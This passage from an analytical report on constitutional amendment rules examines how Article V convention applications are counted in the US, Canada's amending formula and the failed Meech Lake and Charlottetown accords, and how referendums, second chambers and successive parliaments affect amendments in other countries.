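Friends of the Article V Convention, an advocacy group, thinks that every application counts, whatever its subject or age, and that no state can withdraw one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the group finds applications from 49 states and says Congress should have called a convention by 1911.

Natelson also uses the year 1911, but to argue the opposite. Thirteen states had applied by then for a convention to ban polygamy. Counting each state once, these and the 29 that wanted direct election of senators made 32, one more than the threshold. He found no evidence that anyone at the time thought Congress therefore had to call a convention. He points out that if twelve states want a convention on term limits, twelve on the budget and twelve on campaign finance, it doesn't follow that 36 want a convention on any one of them. This seems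 right, because the 34 legislatures required are supposed to want the same thing.

Natelson doesn't require applications to be identical. In the Independence Institute's *New Study*, he says that an application on "fiscal restraints" should count towards a balanced-budget convention, because the wider topic includes the narrower one. But he wouldn't count an application that joins the budget to an unrelated subject, such as term limits. That would exclude the Convention of States applications, but the balanced-budget total would stay the same, since all twenty states that passed them also have a separate balanced-budget application.

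Applications for a convention on any subject, known as plenary applications, are harder to classify. Natelson argues that a legislature adopting one has said it is willing to discuss whatever other states want to. In 2018 he therefore added six states with plenary applications to 27 with balanced-budget ones, for a total of 33, one short of the required 34. Some of the plenary applications were very old, including Illinois's from 1861 and 1903. The preamble to the 1903 application was about electing senators, a question the Seventeenth Amendment settled in 1913. Natelson replied that the operative words asked for a convention without limits and that Illinois had never withdrawn them. He is probably right under the ordinary rules for reading statutes, but it is a stretch to treat a legislature of 1903 as having asked for a balanced budget.

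Natelson's method gives a smaller total today. By Guldenschuh's list, five of the six states (Illinois, New Jersey, New York, Oregon and Washington) have since rescinded. That leaves Kentucky, which applied in 1861, on the eve of the Civil War, because its legislators felt aggrieved by other states' policies. Adding Kentucky to the 28 balanced-budget states, and leaving out Mississippi as Natelson does, gives 28. Publicity about the count may have reduced it. When New Jersey rescinded in 2021, one of its stated reasons was that its plenary application would count towards the 34 (Hanke and Walker, 2026, *It is time for a state to take Congress to court*).

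Natelson leaves out Mississippi because its application specifies the amendment's exact wording and would limit the convention to a yes-or-no vote. In 1993 the House Judiciary Committee considered such applications invalid. This rule mattered more in the early 2010s, when Natelson, in *Count of Legislative Applications for a Balanced Budget Amendment*, found 19 balanced-budget applications, or 20 with Illinois, and thought courts would accept only 15 or 16. The total has risen since, partly because states have reversed their rescissions.

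The age of the applications could reduce the total much further. Some commentators would let an application lapse after seven years, as most proposed amendments do, and others after two to four. Many of the balanced-budget applications date from the 1970s and 1980s, so a seven-year limit would leave the campaign far short of 34. Natelson argues that legislative acts normally last until repealed, and that states can and do rescind applications they no longer want. He also cites the Twenty-seventh Amendment, though most of its ratifications were recent when it was adopted. His best argument is that a limit set by Congress would defeat the purpose of the convention route. In the 1960s some senators wanted to disregard applications more than two years old, although some legislatures met only every second year.

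#### The claim that 34 was reached in 1979

Until 2015 Congress had no consistent way of recording applications, which were scattered through committee papers in the National Archives. In January 2025 the House Judiciary Committee agreed to let the National Federalism Commission, an interstate body preparing for a convention, bring the records up to date. The commission's *Congressional Article V Memorial Analysis Explanation Document* (2025) counts budget and plenary applications together, counts each state once and treats rescissions as valid. On that basis, the number of states with applications reached 34 on 5 February 1979 and stayed at or above 34 until March 2004. It was at least 34 again from April 2016 to August 2017, with a peak of 36.

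In *Congress Has Failed Us*, the commission's executive director, Lee (2025), counts 39 applications in 1979, of which 30 were budget applications and nine were plenary. Hanke and Walker count 40 in 1983, of which 32 were limited to fiscal responsibility. The Congressional Research Service also reports 32 for the old campaign. So for the early 1980s, the two sides agree on the budget applications and disagree about whether eight plenary ones count.

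Hanke and Walker argue that Congress's duty began as soon as the total reached 34, and that later rescissions can't cancel it. They want a state attorney general to sue. The South Carolina General Assembly's *S. 1164* (2026), a resolution introduced in April, would ask the state's attorney general to do this and offers Charleston as the convention site. If Congress still refused, the host state would announce the time and place itself, a step Article V doesn't provide for. The resolution was still in committee in May.

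| Total | Applications counted | Who counts this way |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or 16, early 2010s | Balanced-budget applications likely to survive in court | Natelson |
| 28, late 2026 | All current balanced-budget applications | The balanced-budget campaign |
| 33, 2018 | Balanced-budget applications plus plenary ones | Natelson |
| 39, 1979 | Budget and plenary applications in force then | National Federalism Commission, Hanke and Walker |
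| 49, since 1789 | Every application on any subject, including rescinded ones | Friends of the Article V Convention |

The argument that the duty survives rescission has some force, because otherwise Congress could ignore 34 applications and wait for enough states to rescind theirs. But a court that accepted it would order a convention on behalf of legislatures that have since said they don't want one. Judges would also have to accept the plenary applications and decide that the question isn't one for Congress. Hanke and Walker think it isn't for Congress, since calling a convention is a duty that involves no judgement. The commission is more cautious and says the courts may need to settle how to add applications together.

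### Whether a convention could exceed its subject

Opponents usually object that a convention might ignore its subject and rewrite the Constitution, which they call a runaway convention. This objection comes from both the left and the right. Hanke and Walker name Common Cause and the John Birch Society among the groups that make it, and the chairwoman of the Idaho Republican Party welcomed the Senate committee's vote because of the unpredictable risks of a convention. The Gem State Chronicle's *The Article V Bluff* cites the convention of 1787, which Congress had called only to revise the Articles of Confederation.

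Supporters reply that 38 states would still have to ratify anything the convention proposed. Kansas lawmakers gave this as a reason to apply in their term-limits application, *House Concurrent Resolution No. 5022* (2026). Peterson (2025), opposing a bill to withdraw North Dakota's application, admitted that the requirement might prevent any amendment from passing, but thought the nation would at least get "a televised crash course on the Constitution".

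The requirement that three-fourths of the states ratify an amendment is a strong safeguard against an unpopular proposal, since any thirteen states could stop it. It is weaker if the same party or campaign has influenced most of the states. It also assumes that the convention would leave the ratification rule alone. The delegates of 1787 replaced the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation with one that required approval from only nine state conventions. But the new rule took effect only because the states accepted it, and a convention that tried this today would have to persuade Congress, the courts and the states to accept the change.

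Legislatures have tried to bind a convention in advance. South Carolina's balanced-budget application, *H. 3007* (2024), lets the legislature recall its delegates and makes the application void from the start if the convention considers any change to the Bill of Rights. Nobody has tested whether a state can withdraw its consent this way once a convention is meeting. An Indiana bill, described in BillTrack50's *Article V convention of the states compact* (2026), would form a compact committing member states to keep to the convention's subject and give each state one vote.

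Even a convention's voting rule is in dispute. If each state had one vote and every state attended, 26 delegations could pass a proposal. Eagle Forum, a conservative group that opposes a convention, expects votes in proportion to seats in Congress, which would give California 54 and Rhode Island four.

The Convention of States applications cover any amendment that would limit "the power and jurisdiction of the federal government". An amendment barring Congress from regulating AI companies would fit that description, so a faction could pursue one without the convention exceeding its subject. The faction would still need influence over the delegates and then ratification by 38 states.

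### One text in many legislatures

Convention of States Action asks every legislature to adopt nearly the same text. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1604* (2026) limits the convention to fiscal restraints, federal power and terms of office. Legislators in Kentucky, Iowa and South Dakota introduced bills on the same three subjects in 2026. Kentucky's bill went to a committee in February, and the committee took no recorded vote, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 51* (2026). Iowa's bill passed a House committee by 13 votes to 8, and South Dakota's passed only the Senate.

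Campaigns can easily get bills introduced, since copying a text takes almost no effort, but getting them adopted is much harder. In 2017, legislators in 40 states had introduced 175 applications by August, and the Congressional Research Service reports eight adoptions. In June 2025, Guldenschuh listed 21 states where a Convention of States bill was pending or had already failed that year. Of these, only Kansas has since applied. Easier drafting, by AI or anyone else, would therefore save the campaign little effort, because most of its work is with committee chairs and wavering members, who differ from state to state.

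A state's own rules can be an obstacle, as they were in Kansas. Its constitution had required two-thirds of each chamber to approve an application since 1974, and the campaign had failed there at least five times since 2016, according to the Sunflower State Journal's *Lawmakers file lawsuit over convention of states*. Two Republican legislators sued, and in November 2025 a federal judge struck down the rule, ruling that the power to apply comes from the US Constitution, not state law, as Bloomberg Law's *Federal Court Tosses Kansas Law on US Constitutional Conventions* (2025) reported. The reasoning resembles that of *Hawke v. Smith*. Kansas adopted the application less than four months after the ruling.

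Most scholars add up only applications on the same subject. This rule is meant to make sure that 34 legislatures agree, but it also favours a central campaign that can get them all to adopt the same text. Legislatures that write their own applications may find that theirs don't match, as Mississippi's doesn't. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Joint Resolution 17* (2026), a proposed term-limits application, included an instruction to count it with those of other states.

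Opponents also work nationally, and their arguments are just as easy to copy. They need only one answer to a campaign that sends the same message to fifty legislatures. In Idaho, three Republican senators joined two Democrats to defeat the balanced-budget application, although their party supports a balanced budget. The John Birch Society, whose magazine published Wolverton (2026), *Nothing to Fear but Article V Itself*, has campaigned against a convention among conservative legislators whom Common Cause would be unlikely to persuade.

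Public support has helped these campaigns more than organisation has. *Kansas legislature passes resolution supporting congressional term limits convention* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the Kansas Senate adopted the term-limits application by 30 votes to 8, and that Chamblee cited a Pew survey in which 87% of Americans supported term limits. Convention of States Action, whose request is broader and more partisan, has gained only eight states since 2017. Even the term-limits campaign is twenty states short of the threshold.

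## Canada's amending formula and two failed accords

Article V leaves Congress and the courts to argue about ratification deadlines and whether old or withdrawn votes count. Part V of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 answers most of these questions, but Canadians have still found it very hard to agree on amendments for the whole country. They have passed only one under the general rule, in 1983. Two much larger packages failed, the Meech Lake Accord in 1990 and the Charlottetown Accord in 1992.

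Until 1982, only the British Parliament could change most of Canada's constitution, because federal and provincial politicians had never agreed on a rule for amending it in Canada. In 1981 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau and nine of the ten premiers, who head the provincial governments, settled on one. Quebec's premier, René Lévesque, refused and claimed a veto, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Quebec didn't have one. The Constitution Act, 1982 has applied in Quebec ever since without the approval of its legislature, the National Assembly. Both accords were attempts to win that approval.

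### Five procedures

Part V has five procedures, and the subject of an amendment determines which one applies.

| Procedure | Subjects | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| General formula (section 38) | Anything without a procedure of its own, including the division of powers, the Senate's powers and the choice of senators | Both federal houses and seven provinces with at least half the population |
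| Unanimity (section 41) | The monarchy and its representatives, the make-up of the Supreme Court, a province's minimum number of seats in the House of Commons, the use of English and French, and the amending rules themselves | Both federal houses and all ten provinces |
| Some provinces (section 43) | Provisions that apply to one or more provinces but not all | Both federal houses and each province affected |
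| Parliament alone (section 44) | The federal executive, Senate and House of Commons, apart from the subjects reserved above | Parliament, by ordinary law |
| One province alone (section 45) | The province's own constitution, apart from the office of lieutenant governor, the monarch's representative there | The province's legislature, by ordinary law |

In Canada, the same bodies propose and ratify constitutional amendments. Under the three procedures that involve provinces, either federal house or a provincial legislature can start by passing a resolution, and the others can then pass the same text. Once enough have agreed, the Governor General, the monarch's representative in Ottawa, proclaims the amendment.

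The general formula has two time limits. An amendment can't take effect until a year after the first resolution, unless every province has already voted for or against it, and it lapses if it isn't proclaimed within three years of that resolution. A legislature can also withdraw its approval at any time before the proclamation. Article V contains no time limits and no rule allowing a legislature to withdraw its approval.

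If an amendment under the general formula takes away provincial powers or rights, a legislature can vote to opt out, and the amendment then has no effect in that province. At most three provinces can do this, because seven must agree. If the amendment transfers power over education or culture to Ottawa, the provinces that opt out receive compensation. So a province can avoid such an amendment without blocking it for everyone else. Provinces can't opt out of amendments on some subjects, such as the Senate.

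### How few people can block the general formula

Section 38 uses the latest census, which is the 2021 census until the 2026 counts are available. In 2021 the ten provinces had 36,873,821 residents. Any four provinces can block an amendment. The four smallest, Prince Edward Island, Newfoundland and Labrador, New Brunswick and Nova Scotia, had 2,409,874 residents, or 6.5% of the total. If each legislature follows a bare majority of its residents, about 3.3% of the ten provinces' residents can block an amendment. The equivalent American figures are 4.4% and 2.2%.

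The population requirement matters only if Ontario refuses. Ontario has 38.6% of the population, so any six other provinces bring the total above half. Without Ontario, the other nine have 61.4%, and an amendment fails if provinces with more than 11.4% also refuse. Quebec (23.1%), British Columbia (13.6%) and Alberta (11.6%) can therefore each block an amendment together with Ontario. Alberta exceeds the threshold by only about 50,000 people.

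The least populous coalition that can ratify an amendment is Ontario and the six smallest provinces, with 51.8% of the population. Without the population requirement, the seven smallest provinces could ratify with 24.8%. The United States has no population requirement, and states with 40.4% of the population can ratify. Canada's rule prevents provinces with a minority of the population from ratifying what Suber called a federalist minority amendment, but it doesn't stop legislators from voting against their own citizens.

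Each provincial legislature has only one chamber, and a premier with a majority can usually rely on its votes, so in practice four premiers may be enough to block an amendment.

### Meech Lake, 1987–1990

In 1985 Quebec elected Robert Bourassa, a Liberal who wanted the province to stay in Canada. He wanted it to accept the constitution on five conditions: recognition of Quebec as a "distinct society", a veto over amendments, a say in choosing Supreme Court judges, more control over immigration, and limits on federal spending in provincial matters.

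On 30 April 1987, Prime Minister Brian Mulroney and the ten premiers met at Meech Lake, near Ottawa, with no advisers at the table, and agreed on all five conditions in about nine hours. The premiers gave Quebec its veto by giving one to every province, which moved subjects such as Senate reform from the general formula to unanimity. They also gave every province a role in nominating senators and judges. They settled the legal text on 3 June, after a 19-hour session.

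Most of the accord needed the approval of only seven provinces. But changing the amending rules requires unanimity, and the first ministers treated the text as a single package because Quebec wanted all five of its conditions met, so every part needed the approval of all ten provincial legislatures. The general formula's three-year limit doesn't apply to subjects that require unanimity, but it applied to the whole package because the package contained both kinds of amendment.

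The three years began on 23 June 1987, when Quebec's National Assembly approved the accord. Seven more provinces had approved it by the summer of 1988. The federal Senate rejected it, but the House of Commons passed it again and overrode the Senate. Meanwhile, voters replaced three of the governments that had signed:

- In New Brunswick, Premier Richard Hatfield lost every seat in October 1987 before his legislature had voted. His successor, Frank McKenna, wanted stronger protection for the province's English-speaking and French-speaking communities.
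- In Manitoba, a member of Premier Howard Pawley's own party voted to bring down his government in 1988. Gary Filmon then led a minority government, and the leader of the opposition, Sharon Carstairs, was firmly against the accord.
- In Newfoundland, Clyde Wells won in 1989 after campaigning against the accord. The legislature had already approved it, but withdrew its approval in April 1990.

Opponents had different and sometimes opposite reasons. Trudeau, by then retired, thought the accord gave away too much federal power. Women's groups feared that courts would use the "distinct society" clause to weaken the rights in the Charter, Canada's bill of rights. Indigenous groups objected to being left out of the negotiations. Many people in the western and Atlantic provinces wanted Senate reform, which the accord would have let any one province block. Quebec's separatists thought the accord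 offered too little. Critics of every kind disliked that eleven men had written it in private and presented it to the legislatures as finished.

The accord then lost more support because of Quebec's language law. In December 1988 the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's ban on English-language commercial signs. Bourassa kept the ban for outdoor signs by using a clause in the Charter that lets a legislature override some rights. Filmon withdrew the accord from Manitoba's legislature in protest.

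Mulroney brought the premiers back to Ottawa on 3 June 1990, and after a week they agreed on a second set of amendments to follow the accord. Wells signed only on condition that his legislature or voters would decide. Mulroney then told a newspaper that he had deliberately delayed the meeting until the last few weeks so that he could "roll the dice", which angered Wells and Filmon.

New Brunswick approved the accord on 15 June. In Manitoba, Filmon had so little time left that he needed every member's consent to begin the debate on 12 June. Elijah Harper, the only Indigenous member, held an eagle feather and refused, and kept refusing for days. Debate began on 20 June. On 22 June, the last working day before the deadline, members needed unanimous consent to continue past normal hours, and Harper refused again. Wells then cancelled the vote in Newfoundland, where he expected the accord to lose.

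Harper was speaking for people the negotiators had excluded, so his refusal wasn't capture. But any other member could have used the same rule, so a faction that had won over just one of them could have had the same effect. The rule would normally have delayed the debate by a few days, but it became a veto because only ten days were left before the deadline.

In June 1987 all eleven leaders supported the accord, so the legislatures seemed almost certain to vote the same way. But provincial elections fall on different dates, and over three years they made the legislatures more independent of one another. Even if each of ten legislatures independently has a 95% chance of keeping its premier's promise, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten will. Mexico's state legislatures, by contrast, voted on the judicial reform before any of them could change hands. Extra time helps a ratification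 campaign when each approval is final, but it is a risk when approval must be unanimous and legislatures can withdraw it.

### Charlottetown, 1992

After Meech Lake failed, support for independence rose above 60% in Quebec polls, and the federal government tried again with a wider package. This time the territories and four national Indigenous organisations took part in the negotiations, but Quebec's government stayed away from most of the talks. The leaders reached agreement at Charlottetown on 28 August 1992.

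The Charlottetown Accord kept most of the Meech Lake terms and added something for nearly everyone who had objected to them. It would have recognised an Indigenous right to self-government and made Indigenous governments a third order of government alongside the federal and provincial ones. Each province would have had six elected senators, as the West wanted, and Quebec would have had at least a quarter of the seats in the House of Commons in return for losing Senate seats. The provinces would have gained control of forestry, mining and cultural policy. A clause would have listed the country's fundamental values, and a social charter would have covered goals such as health care.

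Part V gives voters no role in amendments. But British Columbia and Alberta had passed laws requiring a referendum on them, and Quebec had promised to hold a vote by October 1992. Mulroney thought it would look unfair if only three provinces voted, so he called a national referendum for 26 October. Quebec held its own vote that day on the same question. The federal government never said exactly what result would count as approval.

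Voters rejected the accord by 54.97% to 45.03%. Some accounts give 54.3%, which leaves out Quebec.

| Province | Share of population, 2021 | Legislature on Meech Lake | Voted Yes to Charlottetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 38.6% | Approved | 50.1% |
| Quebec | 23.1% | Approved | 43.3% |
| British Columbia | 13.6% | Approved | 31.7% |
| Alberta | 11.6% | Approved | 39.8% |
| Manitoba | 3.6% | Never voted | 38.4% |
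| Saskatchewan | 3.1% | Approved | 44.7% |
| Nova Scotia | 2.6% | Approved | 48.8% |
| New Brunswick | 2.1% | Approved | 61.8% |
| Newfoundland | 1.4% | Approved, then withdrew | 63.2% |
| Prince Edward Island | 0.4% | Approved | 73.9% |

Only four provinces voted Yes, and Ontario did so by about 14,000 votes out of 4.8 million. Five of the eight provinces whose legislatures had approved Meech Lake voted No. Newfoundland, which had withdrawn its approval of Meech Lake, was among the strongest supporters of the new accord.

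The three main federal parties, all ten premiers and most of the large media organisations supported the Yes campaign. It advertised heavily and began with a comfortable lead outside Quebec. It lost some voters because Mulroney was very unpopular and the country was in a recession, but the package was also easy to attack, since a voter who disliked any part of it had a reason to vote No.

The Yes side also had trouble making different arguments in different provinces. Moe Sihota, a British Columbia minister who supported the accord, told critics there that the other premiers had "outgunned" Bourassa. Opponents in Quebec then used the remark against Bourassa. A campaign that tells each province it got the better deal can succeed only if voters don't hear what it says in other provinces.

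### Why the accords failed

One explanation for the failures is that Canada's rules create too many vetoes. This fits Meech Lake well, because eight provinces with more than 93% of the population had approved the accord when it lapsed. The parts that needed only seven provinces would have become law if the first ministers had separated them from the rest. The explanation doesn't fit Charlottetown, which lost the national vote and won only four provinces. Charlottetown would have failed under Canada's general formula, or under a simple majority of voters or of provinces.

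Others blame the lack of public involvement. Critics of Meech Lake thought the process was illegitimate, and the premiers settled the text without public hearings outside Quebec. But before the Charlottetown Accord, the federal government held a large public consultation in 1990 and 1991 and negotiated with more groups. It then let everyone vote, and the accord was defeated more clearly than Meech Lake. Defenders of this explanation can reply that the public still had no part in writing the final text and could only accept or reject all of it. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that voters would have agreed on a different text.

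The third explanation, that Canadians really disagreed about Quebec's place in the country, fits both cases best. Many voters in Quebec rejected Charlottetown because it gave the province too little, while many in the West thought it gave Quebec too much. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing arrangement was in the constitutional core, because any move towards one group was a move away from the other. Looser rules might have let Meech Lake pass in 1990, but the disagreement would have remained, and the provinces that lost would have had a grievance like the one Quebec has had since 1982.

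### Vetoes added since

Canadian politicians and judges have since made large amendments harder, without changing a word of Part V.

In October 1995 Quebec voted on independence, and only 50.58% chose to stay in Canada. Parliament responded in early 1996 with *An Act respecting constitutional amendments*, often called the regional veto law. It bars federal ministers from proposing certain amendments in Parliament until a majority of provinces have consented, including Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, at least two Atlantic provinces that together have half the Atlantic population, and at least two Prairie provinces that together have half the Prairie population. Alberta also has a veto because it has 63% of the Prairie population.

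The smallest coalition that satisfies this law has 93.3% of the population, compared with 51.8% under section 38 alone. It consists of the four largest provinces, Saskatchewan, New Brunswick, and Newfoundland and Labrador. The smallest share of the population that can block an amendment falls from 6.5% to 3.5%, because New Brunswick and Newfoundland and Labrador can now block one together. The other two Atlantic provinces have less than half of the region's population.

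The law is weaker than a constitutional rule. It doesn't apply where a province already has a veto or can opt out, so it mainly affects subjects such as the Senate and the creation of new provinces. It binds only ministers, and Parliament can repeal it by a simple majority. A faction that controlled both federal houses could remove these vetoes, but it would still need seven provinces to agree to an amendment on these subjects.

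The referendum laws in British Columbia and Alberta add the voters of those provinces as consenting bodies, which American states can't do under *Hawke v. Smith*. The provincial legislatures can repeal these laws, as Parliament can repeal the federal law.

The Supreme Court of Canada closed another route in the *Senate Reform Reference* (2014). Prime Minister Stephen Harper's government wanted to limit senators' terms and hold non-binding elections to advise the prime minister on whom to appoint. The government asked whether Parliament could do this alone and how Canada could abolish the Senate. The Court held that elections and term limits needed the general formula because they would change the Senate's basic nature. The House of Commons can override the Senate on amendments, but the Court held that abolition still needed unanimity because Part V gives the Senate a role in amendments, and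 removing the Senate would change the amending rules.

The ruling made it harder for a government to change an institution piece by piece with ordinary laws. It also left Canada with an appointed Senate that few people defend, and it lets a province with 0.4% of the population block its abolition.

### What Canada has still amended

Canada has amended its constitution thirteen times since 1982. Only one amendment, on Indigenous rights in 1983, used the general formula, and none has used the unanimity procedure. Parliament made four on its own, mostly on how to divide seats in the House of Commons. The other eight each concerned a single province and needed approval only from that province and the federal houses. For example, they let Newfoundland and Quebec replace their religious school systems and allowed a bridge to replace the ferries to Prince Edward Island.

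Provinces have also tested how far they can change the constitution alone. In 2022 Quebec's legislature claimed to add clauses to the Constitution Act, 1867, stating that Quebecers form a nation and that French is the province's only official language. Saskatchewan later made additions too. Scholars disagree about whether these additions are valid, but since January 2024 the federal government has included them in its published text of the constitution. Like the Archivist in the United States, officials who publish a constitution can strengthen the case for a disputed amendment, even though they don't decide whether it is valid.

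### Alberta and Quebec in 2025 and 2026

On 19 October 2026 Albertans voted on ten questions, including four proposals for constitutional change. Three-quarters of voters chose to remain in Canada rather than hold a binding vote on separation. Turnout on that question was 70.4%, as Chong (2026) reported in *Referendum Official Results* for the province's election agency.

Open Canada's *Alberta Chose Canada* lists the four constitutional proposals, which would have let provinces choose the judges of their superior courts, abolished the Senate, let provinces opt out of federal programs without losing the money, and given provincial laws priority over federal ones in provincial or shared matters. Early counts showed Albertans supporting such changes, but CityNews' *Some referendum questions flip to 'no' as the count continues in Alberta* (2026) reported that the No side moved ahead three days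 later. All four lost in the official results, with an average No vote of about 55%.

A Yes result in the referendum would have had no legal effect on the constitution. Under the 2014 ruling, abolishing the Senate needs the consent of all ten provinces, and the other three changes would probably have needed seven. Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, conceded that constitutional matters seemed less important to voters and said their scepticism was valid because amendments can take a long time. If she is right, the difficulty of the formula discourages people from supporting an amendment even before a legislature votes on it.

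An earlier vote had shown how little one province's referendum can achieve. In October 2021, 61.7% of voters in Alberta supported removing equalization, the federal payments to poorer provinces, from the constitution. Jason Kenney, then premier, admitted that the proposal probably wouldn't win the support of seven provinces with half the population, according to CTV News' *Alberta barely rejects permanent daylight time; majority supports ending equalization*. Only Saskatchewan's premier had told Kenney he supported it. Kenney wanted the vote mainly as leverage in negotiations with Ottawa.

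Quebec's government tried to write a provincial constitution, which section 45 largely lets a province do alone. Justice minister Simon Jolin-Barrette introduced the bill on 9 October 2025. His party had a majority, but the bill was still unfinished as the session ended in June 2026, and he needed the opposition parties' consent to pass it in time. They refused and he gave up, according to Planète 93.5's *Le projet de constitution de la CAQ meurt dans l'œuf* (2026). As in Manitoba in 1990, the minority could block the measure only because of a deadline.

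Opponents outside the legislature had helped to slow the bill. Ligue des droits et libertés' *Le PL1 aux oubliettes* (2026), a statement by a civil liberties group that opposed the bill, says that more than 800 groups had called for its withdrawal and that it would probably have passed without their campaign. The group has an interest in saying so, but the bill was delayed. An amendment that needs only one body's approval can still be hard to pass when that body has to listen to organised objections.

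On 5 October 2026 Quebec elected a minority government led by the Parti Québécois, which wants independence. Together with Québec solidaire, which also supports independence, it holds a majority of seats, according to Narcity's *Five takeaways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government*. The Parti Québécois leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, has put off a referendum on independence until after Donald Trump leaves office in 2029. He has also suggested ending the province's funding for its lieutenant governor, according to Mediafax's *Se reaprinde lupta pentru independența Québecului*. Abolishing that office would require the consent of all ten provinces, but cutting its budget might leave it with little to do.

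A legislature with a separatist majority has little reason to approve reforms meant to make Canada work better. Unless Parliament repeals the 1996 law, federal ministers can't propose a change such as an elected Senate without Quebec's consent, even if the other nine provinces support it.

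## Adding referendums, second chambers and other kinds of body

All ten of Canada's premiers supported the Charlottetown Accord, but voters in six provinces rejected it. The referendum added a check that ten more legislatures under the same premiers would not have, because voters judged the accord for their own reasons. The value of another consenting body therefore depends less on how many already exist than on who chooses its members, and when.

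Hungary had no such additional body in 2010, when the Fidesz party won 53% of the vote. According to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, the electoral system turned this into more than two-thirds of the seats in the only chamber of parliament, which was enough to amend the constitution. With the majority from this one election, Fidesz repealed a rule requiring the support of four-fifths of members to make a new constitution, then passed a new constitution in 2011 and amended it several times.

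| Added body | Who chooses it, and when | What a faction needs to pass an amendment | What it needs to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second chamber on another cycle | Voters, a part at a time | Success in several elections | A minority of one chamber |
| Next parliament | Voters, at the next general election | Success in two elections in a row | Success in one election |
| Referendum with a double majority | Voters decide directly, on one day | Most voters, and most states or cantons | Half the voters, or half the states or cantons |
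| President or monarch | Voters, parliament or inheritance | One person's consent | One person's refusal |
| Constitutional court | Usually politicians, over many years | No majority of judges against it | A majority of the judges |

### Chambers and parliaments elected at different times

Czech voters elect the whole Chamber of Deputies at once, but they elect senators to six-year terms, a third of them every two years. A constitutional amendment needs three-fifths of both chambers. After terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, the government proposed a constitutional right to use firearms in defence of the state. The Chamber approved it by a wide margin, but the Senate fell seven votes short. The Social Democrats held 25 of the Senate's 81 seats at the time. After the elections of 2018 and 2020 they held three, and in 2021 both chambers approved a second gun-rights amendment.

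The Senate delayed the change until voters had replaced two-thirds of its members. That isn't evidence of capture, since more than 100,000 people had signed a petition for the second amendment. But a faction without such support would have had to hold its position through the same elections. A second chamber gives much less protection if the same parties win it in the same proportions, as they did in Italy for much of the period after 1947.

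Requiring two successive parliaments to agree has a similar purpose, because voters can replace the first parliament before the second one votes. In Greece, a left-wing government proposed a set of amendments before the 2019 election, and the newly elected right-wing majority dropped many of them, including the separation of church and state. The new majority also had more freedom on some points, because if the first parliament approves an amendment by three-fifths, a simple majority in the second can settle its content.

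Belgium and Luxembourg found ways around their versions of the rule. In Belgium, parliament lists the articles it wants to revise, which triggers an election, and the new parliament can change them by a two-thirds majority. A reform of relations between French and Dutch speakers passed the first stage in 1965, but the election brought in a coalition partner that opposed it, and it didn't pass until 1970. For the parliament elected in 2010, Belgian politicians added a temporary clause that let it amend fifteen parts of the constitution without another election. Luxembourg's parliament declared before each scheduled election that it intended to revise the constitution, sometimes listing many articles, so almost every new parliament could amend it. In 2003 Luxembourg replaced the election with a three-month wait.

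This rule does little to deter a party that expects to win the next election. It works best against a faction whose support is temporary or whose methods would be exposed during the campaign.

### Referendums in Australia and Switzerland

In Australia, a constitutional amendment goes from parliament to a referendum, where voting is compulsory and the proposal needs a majority of voters and of states. Voters have approved eight of 45 proposals. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum Background* counts all eight among the 42 proposals put before 1999. Two more failed in 1999, on becoming a republic and on a new preamble, and another failed in October 2023.

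The 2023 proposal would have created a body, called the Voice, to advise parliament and the government on matters affecting Indigenous Australians. The main opposition parties campaigned against it. According to the Australian Electoral Commission (2023), 39.94% voted Yes and 60.06% No, and every state rejected it. Victoria came closest, with 45.85% in favour. In the Australian Capital Territory, 61.29% voted Yes, but votes in the territories count only towards the national total.

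The requirement to win a majority of states has decided few Australian referendums, though in theory it could be a severe obstacle. Tsebelis calculates that the three smallest states have 19.9% of the population, so 9.95% of Australians could block an amendment that everyone else supported. Five of the 37 failed proposals won a national majority but too few states, and The Spectator Australia notes that three of those five had 50.64% of the vote or less. The clearest case is a 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses at the same time. It won 62.22% of the vote, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table of Australian Referendum Results*, but carried only three states when it needed four. Governments may have dropped other proposals because they expected to lose in the smaller states, but we can't tell how many from the referendum record.

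Switzerland's record is similar. In the count by canton, an amendment needs 12 of 23 votes, with 20 cantons having one vote each and six having half a vote. One ballot in Appenzell Inner Rhodes counts as much as 31 in Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *The cantonal majority principle*. In November 2020 an initiative to make companies liable for human rights and environmental harm abroad won 50.7% of the vote but only 8.5 cantonal votes. It was the second popular initiative to lose this way. Constitutional Change's *Swiss votations on November 29, 2020* counts eight such defeats among all other amendments.

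The second count rarely changes the result because it uses the same ballots. The national vote itself is the larger obstacle, at least where the government doesn't control the campaign and the vote count. Russia's government controlled both in 2020.

Swiss citizens can also propose an amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. Voters used this route to ban the building of minarets in 2009. A referendum that replaces parliament's consent makes amendment easier, because a faction that can't win over parliament can still put its amendment to the voters.

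Politicians also fight over whether to add the second majority. Lawyers disagree about whether the Swiss constitution requires a cantonal majority for the package of treaties Switzerland has negotiated with the EU. Bluewin's *Parliament backs controversial plan* (2026) reports that a Senate committee wanted to write the package into the constitution so that both majorities would be necessary. The Senate, whose members represent the cantons, backed a vote by people and cantons, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal* (2026). If parliament requires a cantonal majority, opponents can defeat the treaties by winning enough of the smaller cantons, even if most voters support them.

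### What voters decide when they vote

Italian Prime Minister Matteo Renzi's plan to weaken the Senate was in parliament from April 2014 to April 2016 before going to a referendum (Chiaramonte and Wilson, 2017, *The Great Reform That Never Was*). Former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi supported it at first and later opposed it. Renzi promised to resign if he lost. On 4 December 2016, 59.1% voted No, and he resigned.

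Studies of the vote mostly describe it as a verdict on Renzi, so voters disagreed with parliament partly for reasons unrelated to the amendment. Voters can just as easily approve an amendment because they like the leader proposing it, so a referendum is a weak check on a faction whose leader they admire.

Turnout rules give a faction another way to influence the result. In 2003 Colombians voted on fifteen proposals from President Álvaro Uribe. More than 80% of those voting supported each one, but fourteen failed because turnout fell short of the required 25%. Under such a rule, opponents can win by persuading people to stay at home. A small group can decide the question if there is no turnout rule, as in Botswana, which adopted an amendment on the appointment of judges in 2001 after about 5% of the population voted.

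### Ratifying EU treaties

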